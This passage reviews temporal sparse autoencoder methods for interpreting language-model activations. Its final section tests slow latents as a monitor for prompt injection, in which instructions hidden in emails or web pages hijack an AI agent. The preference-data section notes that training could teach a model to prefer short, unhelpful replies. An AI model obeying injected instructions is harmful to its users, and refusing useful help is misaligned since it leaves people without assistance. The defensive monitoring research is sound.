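The predictable code was also more robust when the researchers added random noise to the activations. Its similarity map still showed blocks of related tokens, which merged into larger blocks as the noise increased. The method's explained variance fell more slowly than the SAEs', which dropped to about zero. Lubana and colleagues interpret the merging blocks as a sign that the code contains structure at several timescales. Averaging alone would produce some robustness, since an equal average over 25 tokens reduces independent noise by a factor of five.

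### Garden-path sentences

A garden-path sentence leads the reader towards a wrong interpretation. In "The old man the boat", most readers first take "old man" as a noun phrase, then find that "man" is the verb and "the old" is its subject. For a few such sentences, clustering the predictable codes grouped the words by the correct reading, while clustering BatchTopK codes grouped them by the misleading one.

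To test this more widely, Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 garden-path sentences and an unambiguous version of each, such as "The sailors man the boat". They averaged the codes within the subject, verb and object phrases and measured the cosine similarities between them. They reasoned that a model has to keep both readings open until it reaches the object, so a code that reflects this should have about the same verb–subject similarity in both kinds of sentence, and a higher verb–object similarity.

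The predictable code fits the first expectation. In the conference version, its verb–subject similarity is 0.47 in one kind of sentence and 0.44 in the other, while a TopK SAE's is 0.09 and 0.38, respectively. But the TopK SAE meets the second expectation as well, with verb–object similarities of 0.78 and 0.75.

The main remaining evidence is that the predictable code stays stable when "old" replaces "sailors". A simpler explanation is that this code is largely insensitive to the ambiguity. The SAE's similarity changes a lot between the two versions, which could mean that the SAE detects the difference between a noun phrase and a clause. The test doesn't show which code is closer to how the language model parses the sentence. Finding out would require changing the code and checking whether the model's interpretation changes.

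### A grid of words

Lubana and colleagues did make such a change in an experiment on context that the model can't have learned in training. They assigned random words, such as "apple" and "car", to the nine points of a three-by-three grid. Then they took a random walk of 500 steps between neighbouring points and listed the words in order. Park and colleagues had earlier found that a language model given such a list starts to predict words that neighbour the current one on the grid, and that its activations take on the shape of the grid.

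In a two-dimensional projection, the predictable code shows the grid clearly, while the SAE codes and the novel code show it only partly. Averaging over recent words may again contribute. On a random walk, the words just before "apple" are its neighbours or their neighbours, so words close together on the grid tend to follow similar words. Averaging alone would therefore reproduce some of the grid.

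The edits are stronger evidence because they test what the model uses. The researchers replaced the last token's position in the projection with that of another word and checked whether the model now predicted that word's neighbours. Editing the predictable code this way worked for only four of the nine words. According to the main text of the longer version, no other code supports such edits, but the appendix reports that two of those four words also responded to edits of the novel code. The result is promising and is the most direct evidence that the predictable code captures something the model uses, but it comes from a single small task, and Lubana and colleagues left it out of the conference version.

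### Dialogue

The last experiment used the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations between a user and an AI assistant. Lubana and colleagues had trained the SAEs and their own method on the base version of Gemma-2-2B, but they took the activations for this experiment from the version tuned for conversation.

In a UMAP projection, only the predictable code clearly separates user tokens from assistant tokens, and it also arranges tokens smoothly from early to late. In one conversation, the predictable code's path has a tortuosity (a measure of how winding it is) of 2.0. The SAE codes' paths are much more jagged, with values between 26.5 and 32.2, but the path of the raw activations is again almost as jagged, at 24.8.

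A code for the speaker would be a good example of a lasting concept. However, most of these excerpts contain one user message followed by one assistant reply, so a code that tracked only position would separate the two speakers fairly well. Conversations with many short turns would be a better test, because the speaker would alternate while the position kept increasing. The conference version moves this experiment to an appendix.

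### Competition during training

The predictable and novel codes compete to reconstruct the same activation. At first, the novel code contributes most of the reconstruction, because reconstructing an activation directly is easier than building it from earlier ones. As the dictionary improves, the attention layer becomes useful. After an unstable period, a successful run ends with the predictable code supplying most of the norm.

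In unsuccessful runs, the novel code suddenly takes over again and the predictable code becomes useless. This was rare with Gemma but frequent with Llama-3.1-8B. Switching the novel code from TopK to BatchTopK made training on Llama stable. The conference version omits these training problems but keeps the Llama results, which look similar to Gemma's. The researchers present this similarity as only an impression because training hadn't finished.

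Lubana and colleagues suggest a better objective, inspired by the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing system by predicting its next state and then correcting the prediction. One term would require the predictable code to reconstruct as much as it can alone, and another would require the novel code to reconstruct only what remains:

$$\|x_t - D z_{p,t}\|_2^2 + \|(x_t - D z_{p,t}) - D z_{n,t}\|_2^2$$

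The second term equals the current reconstruction loss, so the change only adds pressure on the predictable code. This might also reduce how much predictable information ends up in the novel code.

The split failed at a layer about 81% of the way through Llama, where the novel code eventually became dominant. Lubana and colleagues think this reflects the language model itself. Late layers have to predict the next token, so they may discard context that is no longer useful, and the assumptions of ordinary SAEs might then suit those layers. But the learning curve looks much like those of the failed runs at Llama's middle layer, where changing the activation function solved the problem. Training the attention layer alone at both depths would help distinguish the two explanations. If it explained much less of the variance at the deeper layer, the context would have faded there, but if it explained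 about as much, the cause would more likely be competition between the codes.

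## Temporal sparse autoencoders: rewarding agreement between neighbouring tokens

Bhalla and colleagues' temporal SAE (T-SAE) keeps the ordinary SAE encoder but changes the training loss. The encoder processes each activation without access to earlier tokens. During training, activations come in pairs from neighbouring tokens, and an extra loss term rewards some of the latents for having similar values at both. The pairs are shuffled, so each batch still draws on many texts. After training, researchers can use a T-SAE like any other SAE, without the attention layer or dense code of Temporal Feature Analysis.

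### Slow and fast variables

The method assumes that people choose each word based on what they have already said, high-level variables such as their subject and intention, and low-level variables such as the word's grammatical gender. Bhalla and colleagues assume that the high-level variables stay roughly constant through a text. They also assume that these variables alone determine the language model's activation to within some error, which the low-level variables account for.

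Thomas Griffiths and colleagues made a similar division in computational linguistics in 2004. In their statistical model of text, a document's topics determine the content words, while a chain of word classes determines where those words go and supplies the other words.

The second assumption is doubtful. In Temporal Feature Analysis, the predictable part of the activation explained only 11–17% of the variance. Predictable information doesn't necessarily change slowly, but if slow variables explain similarly little, the latents reserved for them will either have to represent fast-changing information too or reconstruct the activation badly.

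### The contrastive loss

The first 20% of a T-SAE's latents form the high-level group. As in a Matryoshka SAE, training requires one reconstruction from this group alone, $\hat{x}_{H}$, and another from all the latents, $\hat{x}$. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\big\|x_t^{(i)} - \hat{x}_{H,t}^{(i)}\big\|_2^2 + \big\|x_t^{(i)} - \hat{x}_t^{(i)}\big\|_2^2\Big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$$

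where $\alpha$ is 1 in the main experiments. Write $z_t^{(i)}$ for the high-level part of the code at the current token of pair $i$, $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ for the high-level part at the token before, and $s$ for cosine similarity. The contrastive term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(j)})}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s(z_t^{(j)},\,z_{t-1}^{(j)})}}{\sum_{i} e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(j)})}}$$

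The first half compares each current token with all the previous tokens in the batch. It is small when the current token's code is closer to its own neighbour's code than to those from other pairs. The second half compares each previous token with all the current tokens in the same way.

Suppose a batch has three pairs, from a biology article, a contract and a recipe. The code for the biology article's current token has a similarity of 0.9 with its own previous token, 0.2 with the contract's and 0.1 with the recipe's. Its term in the first half is

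$$-\log \frac{e^{0.9}}{e^{0.9} + e^{0.2} + e^{0.1}} = -\log\frac{2.46}{4.79} \approx 0.67$$

The best possible value is 0.55, when the similarities are 1, 0 and 0. Similarities can't fall below 0 because codes have no negative entries. If the code were the same at every token of every text, all three similarities would be 1 and the term would be $\log 3$, or about 1.10.

The earlier example of a noun followed by a verb in a biology text shows how this could sort the latents. The biology component has length 3 and the word-class components have length 4. If the high-level group has combined latents for "noun in a biology text" and "verb in a biology text", the two tokens' codes share no latents and their similarity is 0. With separate latents for biology, nouns and verbs, the similarity is $9/25 = 0.36$. Moving the word-class latents to the low-level group, which the contrastive term ignores,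 raises the similarity to 1. However, the high-level reconstruction then misses the whole word-class component, which adds 16 to its squared error at each token. The move therefore improves the contrastive term but worsens the high-level reconstruction term.

The formula implies that the comparison with other texts also has side effects. For a large batch, each term is roughly a constant, minus the similarity to the true neighbour, plus the average similarity to everything in the batch. A latent for English persists through a whole document, but it also fires in most other documents, so it raises both similarities and does little to reduce the loss. If a batch contains two biology articles, the loss pushes their codes apart, because it rewards whatever identifies a particular passage, and the topic is only part of that.

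### Ruling out a constant code

Penalising change directly, with a term such as $\|z_t - z_{t-1}\|_2^2$, would be simpler, but this penalty is zero if the high-level code never changes or is always empty. The reconstruction terms discourage both, but if the penalty is strong enough, the lowest total loss could still come from using only the low-level latents for reconstruction.

Researchers who study learning from sequences have dealt with this problem before. Slow feature analysis minimises the average squared change in each function it extracts from a signal. Wiskott and Sejnowski required each function to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which excludes constants, and to be uncorrelated with the others, which prevents them from all representing the same slow quantity. Peter Földiák had used a similar idea in 1991 to explain how a visual system could learn to recognise an object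 as it moves.

Time-contrastive learning, which Aapo Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka introduced in 2016, replaces the constraints with a classification task. They cut a signal into segments and train a network to tell which segment each data point came from. A constant feature can't distinguish the segments. The T-SAE's loss is similar, with the other texts in the batch as the wrong answers. Its mathematical form comes from contrastive predictive coding, which Aaron van den Oord and colleagues published in 2018.

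### Reconstruction and smoothness

Bhalla and colleagues trained T-SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs of the same size and sparsity. The Matryoshka SAEs had the same 20%/80% split as the T-SAEs but no contrastive term, so they served as a baseline for its effect.

To measure smoothness, the researchers took each active latent's largest change between neighbouring tokens in a passage, relative to the change in the activation, and averaged the results over latents and passages. Lower values mean smoother latents.

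| | Variance explained | Smoothness, all latents | Smoothness, first 20% | Smoothness, other 80% | Automated interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, T-SAE | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.13 | – | – | 0.83 |
| Pythia-160M, T-SAE | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M, Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
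| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 0.95 | 0.13 | – | – | 0.85 |

The contrastive term reduces the variance explained by at most 0.01. It also barely improves the smoothness of the code as a whole, because the high-level latents are smoother than a Matryoshka SAE's, the low-level ones are less smooth, and the two differences nearly cancel. So the T-SAE mainly separates slowly changing signals from quickly changing ones. In the Matryoshka SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the general latents at the front are less smooth than the narrower ones behind them, which confirms that a latent can be useful on many tokens without persisting from one token to the next.

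### Topic, passage and part of speech

For their main test, Bhalla and colleagues used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects. They took the last 20 tokens of each question and trained probes to recover three labels from the codes: the question's subject, which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. Some probes used only 1, 5, 10 or 20 latents, and others used all of them.

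T-SAEs clearly outperformed both kinds of ordinary SAE on subject and source question, and did about as well on part of speech. The results were similar on Wikipedia and a collection of web pages, and for both language models.

The improvement in identifying the source question is less surprising, because training rewards nearly the same ability by encouraging similar codes for tokens from the same passage and different codes for tokens from different passages. Recovering the subject is a better test, since it requires the codes to capture what different questions on the same subject have in common. But if tokens from one question appear in both the training and test data, a probe could get the subject right by identifying the question.

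When the researchers probed the two groups of latents separately, the high-level group contained more information about subject and source, but information about part of speech was spread equally over both. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to the Matryoshka part of the loss, which requires the high-level latents to reconstruct as much of the activation as they can. Meaning and grammar are therefore only partly separated, with much of the lasting information in the high-level group but grammar still in both.

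### Changing the parts of the method

Further experiments on Pythia-160M varied the loss and the size of the high-level group. The table shows how probe accuracy with five latents, and the smoothness of the high-level latents, changed relative to the normal T-SAE:

| Change to the method | Subject | Source question | Part of speech | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast with a random token from the previous 25 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
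| 50% of latents in the high-level group | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| 10% of latents in the high-level group | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Squared penalty on change, no contrast | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 | +0.07 |

The first row is the most informative. Requiring codes to agree over longer distances made it much easier to tell which question a token came from, but slightly harder to tell the subject. If a topic were simply something that lasts, this requirement should have made topics easier to find. The result is what one would expect if the loss mainly teaches the SAE to recognise individual passages.

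The last row supports the contrastive loss over the simpler penalty, but not for the reason given, which was that the simpler penalty could make the code constant. Instead, the simpler penalty made the high-level latents less smooth, with a score of about 0.16, compared with 0.12 for a Matryoshka SAE that had no penalty on change. A penalty on change should make latents smoother, so this may not have been a good version of the simpler method.

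### Spliced texts

Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts to see how the codes behave when the subject changes. One sequence consists of a biology question about herbicide, a letter from Charles Darwin, a Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and a question about abelian groups. The eight most active T-SAE latents change noticeably at the boundaries between texts and vary fairly little within each text. Several have descriptions that fit the text, such as "historical literature and academic writing" for the *Animal Farm* article.

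Another sequence moved from Newton's *Principia* in Latin to a genetics question and then the Bhagavad Gita. The most active T-SAE latents included ones for non-English text and for worship. The most active Matryoshka SAE latents included ones for the word "the" and for the ends of sentences, which fired throughout all three texts and fluctuated from token to token. Some ordinary latents in the first sequence stayed on almost continuously, but they didn't distinguish one text from the next. Penalising similarity to other texts should help with that. These are only two sequences, though, and few real documents change subject so completely.

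Some T-SAE latents keep firing after the text they relate to has ended. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the language model is still representing the earlier text, and that the T-SAE detects this. This is plausible because the T-SAE has no memory and can respond only to the current activation. The latents might instead represent something broader than their descriptions suggest, that also appears in the later text. Running the later text by itself would distinguish the two explanations, because a latent that depends on the earlier text would then stay off.

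### Preference data

Bhalla and colleagues also used a T-SAE to study a dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the less harmful of two AI replies. For the first 1,000 examples, they calculated which latents were more active on average in rejected replies than in chosen ones.

Many of the top latents were expected, such as "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions". Others were puzzling, including "transition words and phrases" and "legal and formal language". These turned out to be related to reply length. Rejected replies averaged 49.2 tokens and chosen ones 37.8. When one reply was harmful and the other useless, people tended to choose the useless one, which was often a single irrelevant sentence. A model trained on this data could learn to prefer short, unhelpful replies.

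Counting tokens would have revealed the same pattern, but the latents gave a reason to count them. It is less clear that the T-SAE was needed. The comparison was with a public Matryoshka SAE from Neuronpedia, whose top latents included "specific bicycle components". That SAE has about twice as many latents, and they are much more specific, so the difference can't be attributed to the contrastive loss. The T-SAE's own top latent was described as "varied text concepts", which is also uninformative.

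### Steering

Steering means changing a model's activations to influence what it writes. For 30 concepts, including medical case reports, cryptography and vaccines, Bhalla and colleagues raised the corresponding latent to values between 10 and 15,000. They then converted the code back into an activation and added the part of the original activation that the SAE had not reconstructed. Another language model graded how strongly the concept appeared in the resulting text and how coherent the text was.

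The T-SAE gave a better combination of the two grades than either a matching Matryoshka SAE or the Neuronpedia SAE. When the researchers steered strongly towards medical case reports, the T-SAE still produced readable medical prose, while the Matryoshka SAE produced a string of repeated digits. They suggest that high-level latents suit steering because steering holds a latent at a raised value over a whole passage, much as these latents behave normally.

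However, the index numbers of the steered latents suggest that about a quarter of the T-SAE's latents were in its low-level group. About half of the Matryoshka SAE's were outside the first 20%, so the comparison was partly between general latents and narrow ones. If the T-SAE makes general latents easier to find for a given concept, that could be a real advantage, but grading the two groups separately would show how much of the improvement comes from persistence.

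### Is meaning slow?

Luo and colleagues object that the T-SAE's designers decide in advance which latents should carry lasting information. The designers do fix the number of these latents, but the concepts they represent are learned in training. The more serious limitation is that the T-SAE has only two groups of latents. A sentence, a paragraph and a book differ greatly in length, but the contrastive loss doesn't distinguish between them. Bhalla and colleagues suggest adding groups for several timescales, which would take more memory. Even two groups require an extra set of activations in every batch.

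A broader objection is that lasting and being meaningful are different properties. Indentation in a computer program lasts for pages, while a "not" that reverses a sentence, or the point in a proof where the writer gives up on an approach, may take a single token. These brief but meaningful features can only go in the low-level group with commas and plural endings, and nothing in the loss helps to distinguish them from the rest of that group.

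In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a T-SAE and an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba. They tested whether the codes could detect backtracking, where a writer abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. After they removed cue words such as "wait", both SAEs found less than 5% of the cases. An SAE trained on averages over longer stretches of text did far better, so the information was available in the model. The T-SAE was better than the BatchTopK SAE at finding passages from the same document that shared few words, ranking the right one in its top five 64.1% of the time. One would expect this advantage, since the T-SAE's loss rewards codes that stay the same between neighbouring tokens.

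*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) makes the related point that latents for concepts commonly fire at scattered positions in a text. This is limited evidence that the concepts themselves are intermittent, because it comes from ordinary SAEs, where thresholds and absorption can stop a latent from firing at some tokens even while its concept is present. A T-SAE might reduce this scatter.

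It isn't clear how much the T-SAE's loss makes its high-level latents persist across tokens. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports a check on a single text. The T-SAE's most active high-level latent changed at 63 of every 100 tokens, compared with 58 for an ordinary SAE. But when the researchers grouped similar high-level codes together, the T-SAE stayed in the same group for an average of 4.6 tokens, about twice as long as the ordinary SAE. These results are compatible because the loss compares whole codes. If two latents have values of 5.0 and 4.9 at one token and 4.9 and 5.0 at the next, the most active latent has changed, but the similarity is above 0.999. One text is too little evidence to be sure, but someone who reads a T-SAE's code one latent at a time may still see the latents change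 often.

### Later uses

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) applies a T-SAE to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a program checks each answer and training reinforces the correct attempts. The researchers trained one T-SAE on a version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and used it, unchanged, to compare versions of the model trained on easy, medium and hard problems. They looked for latents that became more closely associated with reasoning words under only one kind of training, and found 5 for easy problems, 4 for medium and 35 for hard. Only 5 of the 35 had a clear interpretation, such as one for "implies" and "necessarily". The researchers think the others are probably statistical artefacts.

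They also gave more weight during training to tokens that preceded large changes in the reasoning latents. The average score on five mathematics tests was 38.4, compared with 36.7 for normal training on all the problems. Most of that difference comes from two extra correct answers on a test with 30 questions.

This study doesn't show that the temporal loss was useful. Its only comparison with an ordinary SAE counts how many latents respond most strongly to each type of token. The T-SAE has nearly the same number of latents for reasoning words (2,875, against 2,837 in the ordinary SAE), although it has far fewer for punctuation and spaces. The study also selects latents by how they respond to particular words, so it makes little use of the lasting concepts that T-SAEs are supposed to capture.

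*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adapts the contrastive loss to video, and one variant also compares neighbouring patches within a frame. It describes the weight on the contrastive term as controlling a trade-off between faithful reconstruction and a code suited to a particular task, because both objectives share the same limited number of active latents.

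## Persistent sparse autoencoders: a learned timescale for each latent

Before training begins, a T-SAE reserves a fixed share of its latents for lasting information. The Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues instead gives every latent its own running average over past tokens, and training adjusts how far back each average reaches.

### A running average for each latent

The encoder is the same as in a BatchTopK SAE. At token $t$, it computes a sparse code $a^{(t)}$ from the current activation alone. Each latent $j$ also has a state, which combines its previous state with its new value:

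$$h_j^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)} + \lambda_j\, h_j^{(t-1)}$$

The decoder then reconstructs the activation from the states instead of the code:

$$\hat{x}^{(t)} = W_{\text{dec}}\, h^{(t)} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

States start each text at zero. The persistence coefficient $\lambda_j$ lies between 0 and a maximum of 0.999. When $\lambda_j$ is 0, the state equals the current code and the latent behaves as in an ordinary SAE. The limit of about 20 active latents per token applies only to the code, so the state can have many more nonzero entries.

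The loss doesn't reward persistence directly, so a coefficient grows only if carrying old values forward improves later reconstructions. For example, suppose a topic has a steady strength of 3, but the sparsity budget lets its latent fire only at every other token. An ordinary SAE has a squared error of 9 at each missed token, or 4.5 on average. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the latent fires at 5.4, its state alternates between 3.6 and 1.8, and the average error falls to 0.9.

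Higher coefficients give the state a longer half-life, which is the time it takes to lose half its value without new input:

| $\lambda$ | Half-life in tokens | State after one activation of 1 | State after 256 activations of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.001 | 0.23 |

A slow latent therefore needs strong or repeated input. At 0.99, a single activation of 1 leaves a state of only 0.01, and reaching 1 in one step would take an activation of 100. Luo and colleagues trained on sequences of 256 tokens, so a latent at the ceiling would get less than a quarter of the way to its final level before the sequence ended.

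This lag can add a lot of error. Suppose a topic with a strength of 3 begins, lasts for a long time and then stops, while its latent fires at 3 throughout. With a coefficient of 0.99, the total squared error while the state rises equals the error from leaving the topic out entirely for 49 tokens. The error after the topic stops is just as large. With a coefficient of 0.9, each of these errors is equivalent to leaving the topic out for only about four tokens.

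The encoder could shorten the rise by outputting larger values at first, but it doesn't receive the state, so it has no direct measure of how much of the topic the state already contains. The look-back SAE that nostalgebraist proposed would have this information. The encoder also can't clear the state when a topic ends, because codes have no negative entries and the state therefore never falls below $\lambda_j$ times its previous value.

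### The coefficients that training finds

Most of the learned memories are very short. For Pythia-160M, the median coefficient of 0.13 gives a half-life of a third of a token, and the 95th percentile of 0.44 gives less than one token. Even in Pythia-12B, the half-life at the 95th percentile is only about a token and a half.

The slow latents that Luo and colleagues list for Gemma-2-2B have half-lives from about three tokens (self-acceptance and emotional support) to eight (cosmology). Those listed for Pythia-160M have shorter half-lives. One for Banach spaces has a coefficient of 0.37, or a half-life of 0.7 tokens. The paper lists it among the slowest 1%, which can't be right if the 95th percentile of the coefficients is 0.44.

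These values don't depend much on the training setup. Starting every coefficient at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, or at random, gave medians between 0.134 and 0.142. Lengthening the training sequences from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median only from 0.122 to 0.151, and the 95th percentile from 0.39 to 0.50. Short training sequences therefore don't seem to be the main reason for the short memories.

Luo and colleagues also tried sharing coefficients between latents. When the whole dictionary shared a single coefficient, it settled at about 0.04, which makes the model almost an ordinary SAE. With 100 coefficients, the 95th percentile was 0.18, compared with 0.44 when each latent had its own. So a minority of latents benefit from a longer memory, which a shared coefficient hides.

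When Luo and colleagues sorted latents into five equal groups by coefficient, the groups with higher coefficients also had higher median persistence along the latents' directions. The coefficients can match this persistence only approximately, because the signal along a latent's direction in ordinary SAEs fades quickly at first and then slowly, while a running average loses the same fraction at every token. A coefficient chosen to match the fitted persistence curve at lags of 1 and 64 tokens would keep 86% of the one-token value at a lag of eight, where the curve has fallen to 51%.

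Larger language models tend to have higher coefficients. Across ten models from the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families, the rank correlation between model size and median coefficient is 0.93. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models devote more latents to long-range context, but they haven't tested this. The sparsity budget might also explain the correlation. All ten SAEs have 16,384 latents and a budget of 20, which may be more restrictive for larger models. Past values would then be more useful for representing concepts that the budget excludes.

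### Reconstruction from a denser state

A Persistent SAE reconstructs activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, but its decoder reads a much denser list of numbers. On average, the state has 476 nonzero entries for Pythia-160M and 560 for Gemma-2-2B. To test whether the extra entries matter, Luo and colleagues kept only the largest 20 or more at each token, set the rest to zero and measured the variance explained:

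| | Largest 20 | Largest 40 | All entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Pythia-160M, Matryoshka | 0.907 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| Pythia-160M, Persistent SAE | 0.921 | 0.931 | 0.933 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 0.717 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka | 0.694 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Persistent SAE | 0.689 | 0.718 | 0.725 |

Most of the extra entries are small remainders of earlier activations, and 40 entries recover nearly all of the quality. With only 20, though, the Persistent SAE for Gemma-2-2B loses 0.036, about three times as much as the ordinary SAEs, and ends up slightly below both of them. Luo and colleagues describe the Persistent SAE's result as within the range of the standard SAEs, which is true for Pythia-160M but not for Gemma-2-2B. The Persistent SAE's code also has slightly more active latents per token (22.6, compared with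 19.7 for BatchTopK).

Even with all its entries, the Persistent SAE hardly improves on BatchTopK for Pythia-160M and does slightly worse for Gemma-2-2B. This is consistent with the earlier experiment in which adding past codes to an ordinary SAE removed less than 1% of its error. The method is therefore worth using only if its slow latents are useful.

### Fast and slow latents

Luo and colleagues call the 1% of latents with the highest coefficients (164 latents) slow and the half with the lowest coefficients (8,192) fast. They scored both groups with automated interpretability, using the code $a$ instead of the state. Fast latents were easier to explain than slow ones, and for both language models they scored at least as well as the best ordinary SAE. Examples of fast latents include one for the word "function" in JavaScript and one for the phrase "U.S. Pat. No."

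Slow latents scored lower. Their descriptions tend to name broad subjects, such as population-based cancer research, but the test requires predicting which tokens a latent fires on. A description can be right about the subject of a passage and still be a poor guide to where in the passage the latent fires.

The places where slow latents fire make this worse. Luo and colleagues found that, relative to how common each kind of word was, the 20% of latents with the lowest coefficients fired disproportionately on nouns, while the 20% with the highest did so on punctuation and conjunctions. Read by themselves, those tokens give little indication of the subject. Other researchers have found that language models store much contextual information at punctuation, so these may be efficient places to update a topic.

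This resembles the spurious localization that nostalgebraist described, and the recurrence doesn't remove it from the code. On the smoothness measure from the previous section, where lower is smoother, the code of the slow latents scores 0.21 for Pythia-160M and 0.26 for Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.13–0.15 for the other SAEs. The states of the slow latents score 0.05 and 0.03. Part of the code's roughness comes from scale, since a latent with a coefficient of 0.9 has to fire at 30 to add 3 to its state. Still, the states are smooth because of the averaging, so seeing how long a topic lasts requires looking at the state.

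### Following the subject of a text

To test whether slow latents capture topics, Luo and colleagues joined segments of MMLU questions on different subjects and trained a probe to identify the subject at each token. They tested the probe on whole source documents held out from training. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random token from a given subject above a random token from another subject, which is 0.5 for guessing.

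For Gemma-2-2B, the states of the slowest 1% of latents gave an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.83 for all 16,384 latents and 0.56 for a random 1%. The coefficients are learned without any labels, but using them to select latents that are informative about the subject worked almost as well as using the subject labels.

Luo and colleagues also looked at one sequence of four sentences on different subjects. Tokens in the same sentence were more similar on average than tokens in different sentences, by 0.57 using the slow latents' states but only 0.03 using the same latents' codes. As with the predictable code in Temporal Feature Analysis, averaging alone explains some of the larger gap. The probing result is better evidence, since averaging meaningless values wouldn't help a probe identify subjects in new documents.

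It's less clear what the probe is using. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a code can be stable over time because the same word forms recur. Questions and other documents on abstract algebra, for example, repeat "group" and "ring". The researchers propose varying continuity of meaning, repetition of words and novelty of information separately, which would show whether slow latents still identify a subject when the vocabulary changes.

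Although each latent has its own memory, subject information also seems to belong more to groups of latents than to individual ones. For each latent, Luo and colleagues found the eight others that most often fired within 16 tokens of it, relative to chance. They then followed a segment on one subject with a new document on the same subject or a different one. The eight partners were more active when the subject continued, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. The latent itself showed a smaller difference, and random latents with similar firing rates and coefficients showed none.

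### Smoothing a finished SAE

A simpler approach would be to train an ordinary SAE and average its codes over time afterwards. Luo and colleagues tried this with their BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B, leaving its encoder unchanged. Some versions used one fixed coefficient for every latent, and another learned a coefficient for each. The table shows the results after they refitted the decoder to the averaged codes:

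| | Variance explained | Subject AUC, 1% of latents | Subject AUC, all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, no smoothing | 0.73 | 0.52 (random) | 0.79 |
| Smoothed, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.66 | 0.60 (random) | 0.85 |
| Smoothed, $\lambda = 0.9$ | 0.33 | 0.64 (random) | 0.91 |
| Smoothed, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 0.12 | 0.65 (random) | 0.87 |
| Smoothed, learned coefficients | 0.73 | 0.56 (slowest) | 0.81 |
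| Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.80 (slowest) | 0.83 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that training the latents and their timescales together is necessary, and the table supports this if the goal is a small set of subject latents in an SAE that also reconstructs well. Learning the coefficients afterwards preserved reconstruction, but the slowest latents were barely more informative about the subject than random ones. (This version had only 890,000 tokens to learn from, which might have held it back.)

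Of the methods in the table, though, an ordinary SAE smoothed with a coefficient of 0.9 tracks the subject best, with an AUC of 0.91 compared with 0.83 for the Persistent SAE. It reconstructs badly because the averaging also blurs latents for single words, but this needn't matter for monitoring. One could use the smoothed codes to track topics and the original codes for everything else.

The comparison at 1% also favours the Persistent SAE, because the versions with fixed coefficients had no ranking and used random latents. One could instead rank an ordinary SAE's latents by measured persistence, which also needs no labels, and smooth the top 1% with a coefficient of 0.9. Luo and colleagues don't report this test, which would show how much of the gap between 0.64 and 0.80 comes from joint training and how much from choosing the right latents.

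### Monitoring for prompt injection

Luo and colleagues use prompt injection as a practical test, in which an attacker hides instructions for an AI agent in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agent may act on the instructions hundreds of tokens later, so a monitor would ideally still detect the attack then.

They used transcripts from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks and attacks for AI agents. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was the agent in these transcripts, which covered banking, travel and office tasks. The attack transcripts include only cases where the agent didn't carry out the attacker's instruction, because an action such as a fraudulent transfer would make later detection too easy. Gemma-2-2B then processed the transcripts as a separate monitor. The researchers trained a probe on Gemma's codes at the end of the untrusted text and tested the same probe up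 to 350 tokens later.

Fast latents and ordinary SAEs gave the best detection at the end of the untrusted text. At later tokens, their accuracy fell towards chance, while the slow latents' states kept a clearer signal.

It seems unlikely that the states stored the signal for that long. With a coefficient of 0.92, the highest that Luo and colleagues list, less than 2% of a state remains after 50 tokens and essentially nothing after 350. To keep even a tenth of its value for 350 tokens, a latent would need a coefficient above 0.993. Some of the 164 slow latents may be that slow, since the listed ones are only examples. Otherwise, Gemma's attention layers must be bringing information about the injection forward, and the slow latents must be firing on it again. Averaging over recent tokens would then help the probe detect this weak signal. Rerunning the test with the states set to zero just after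 the injection would distinguish the two explanations. Smoothed codes from an ordinary SAE would also be a useful comparison.

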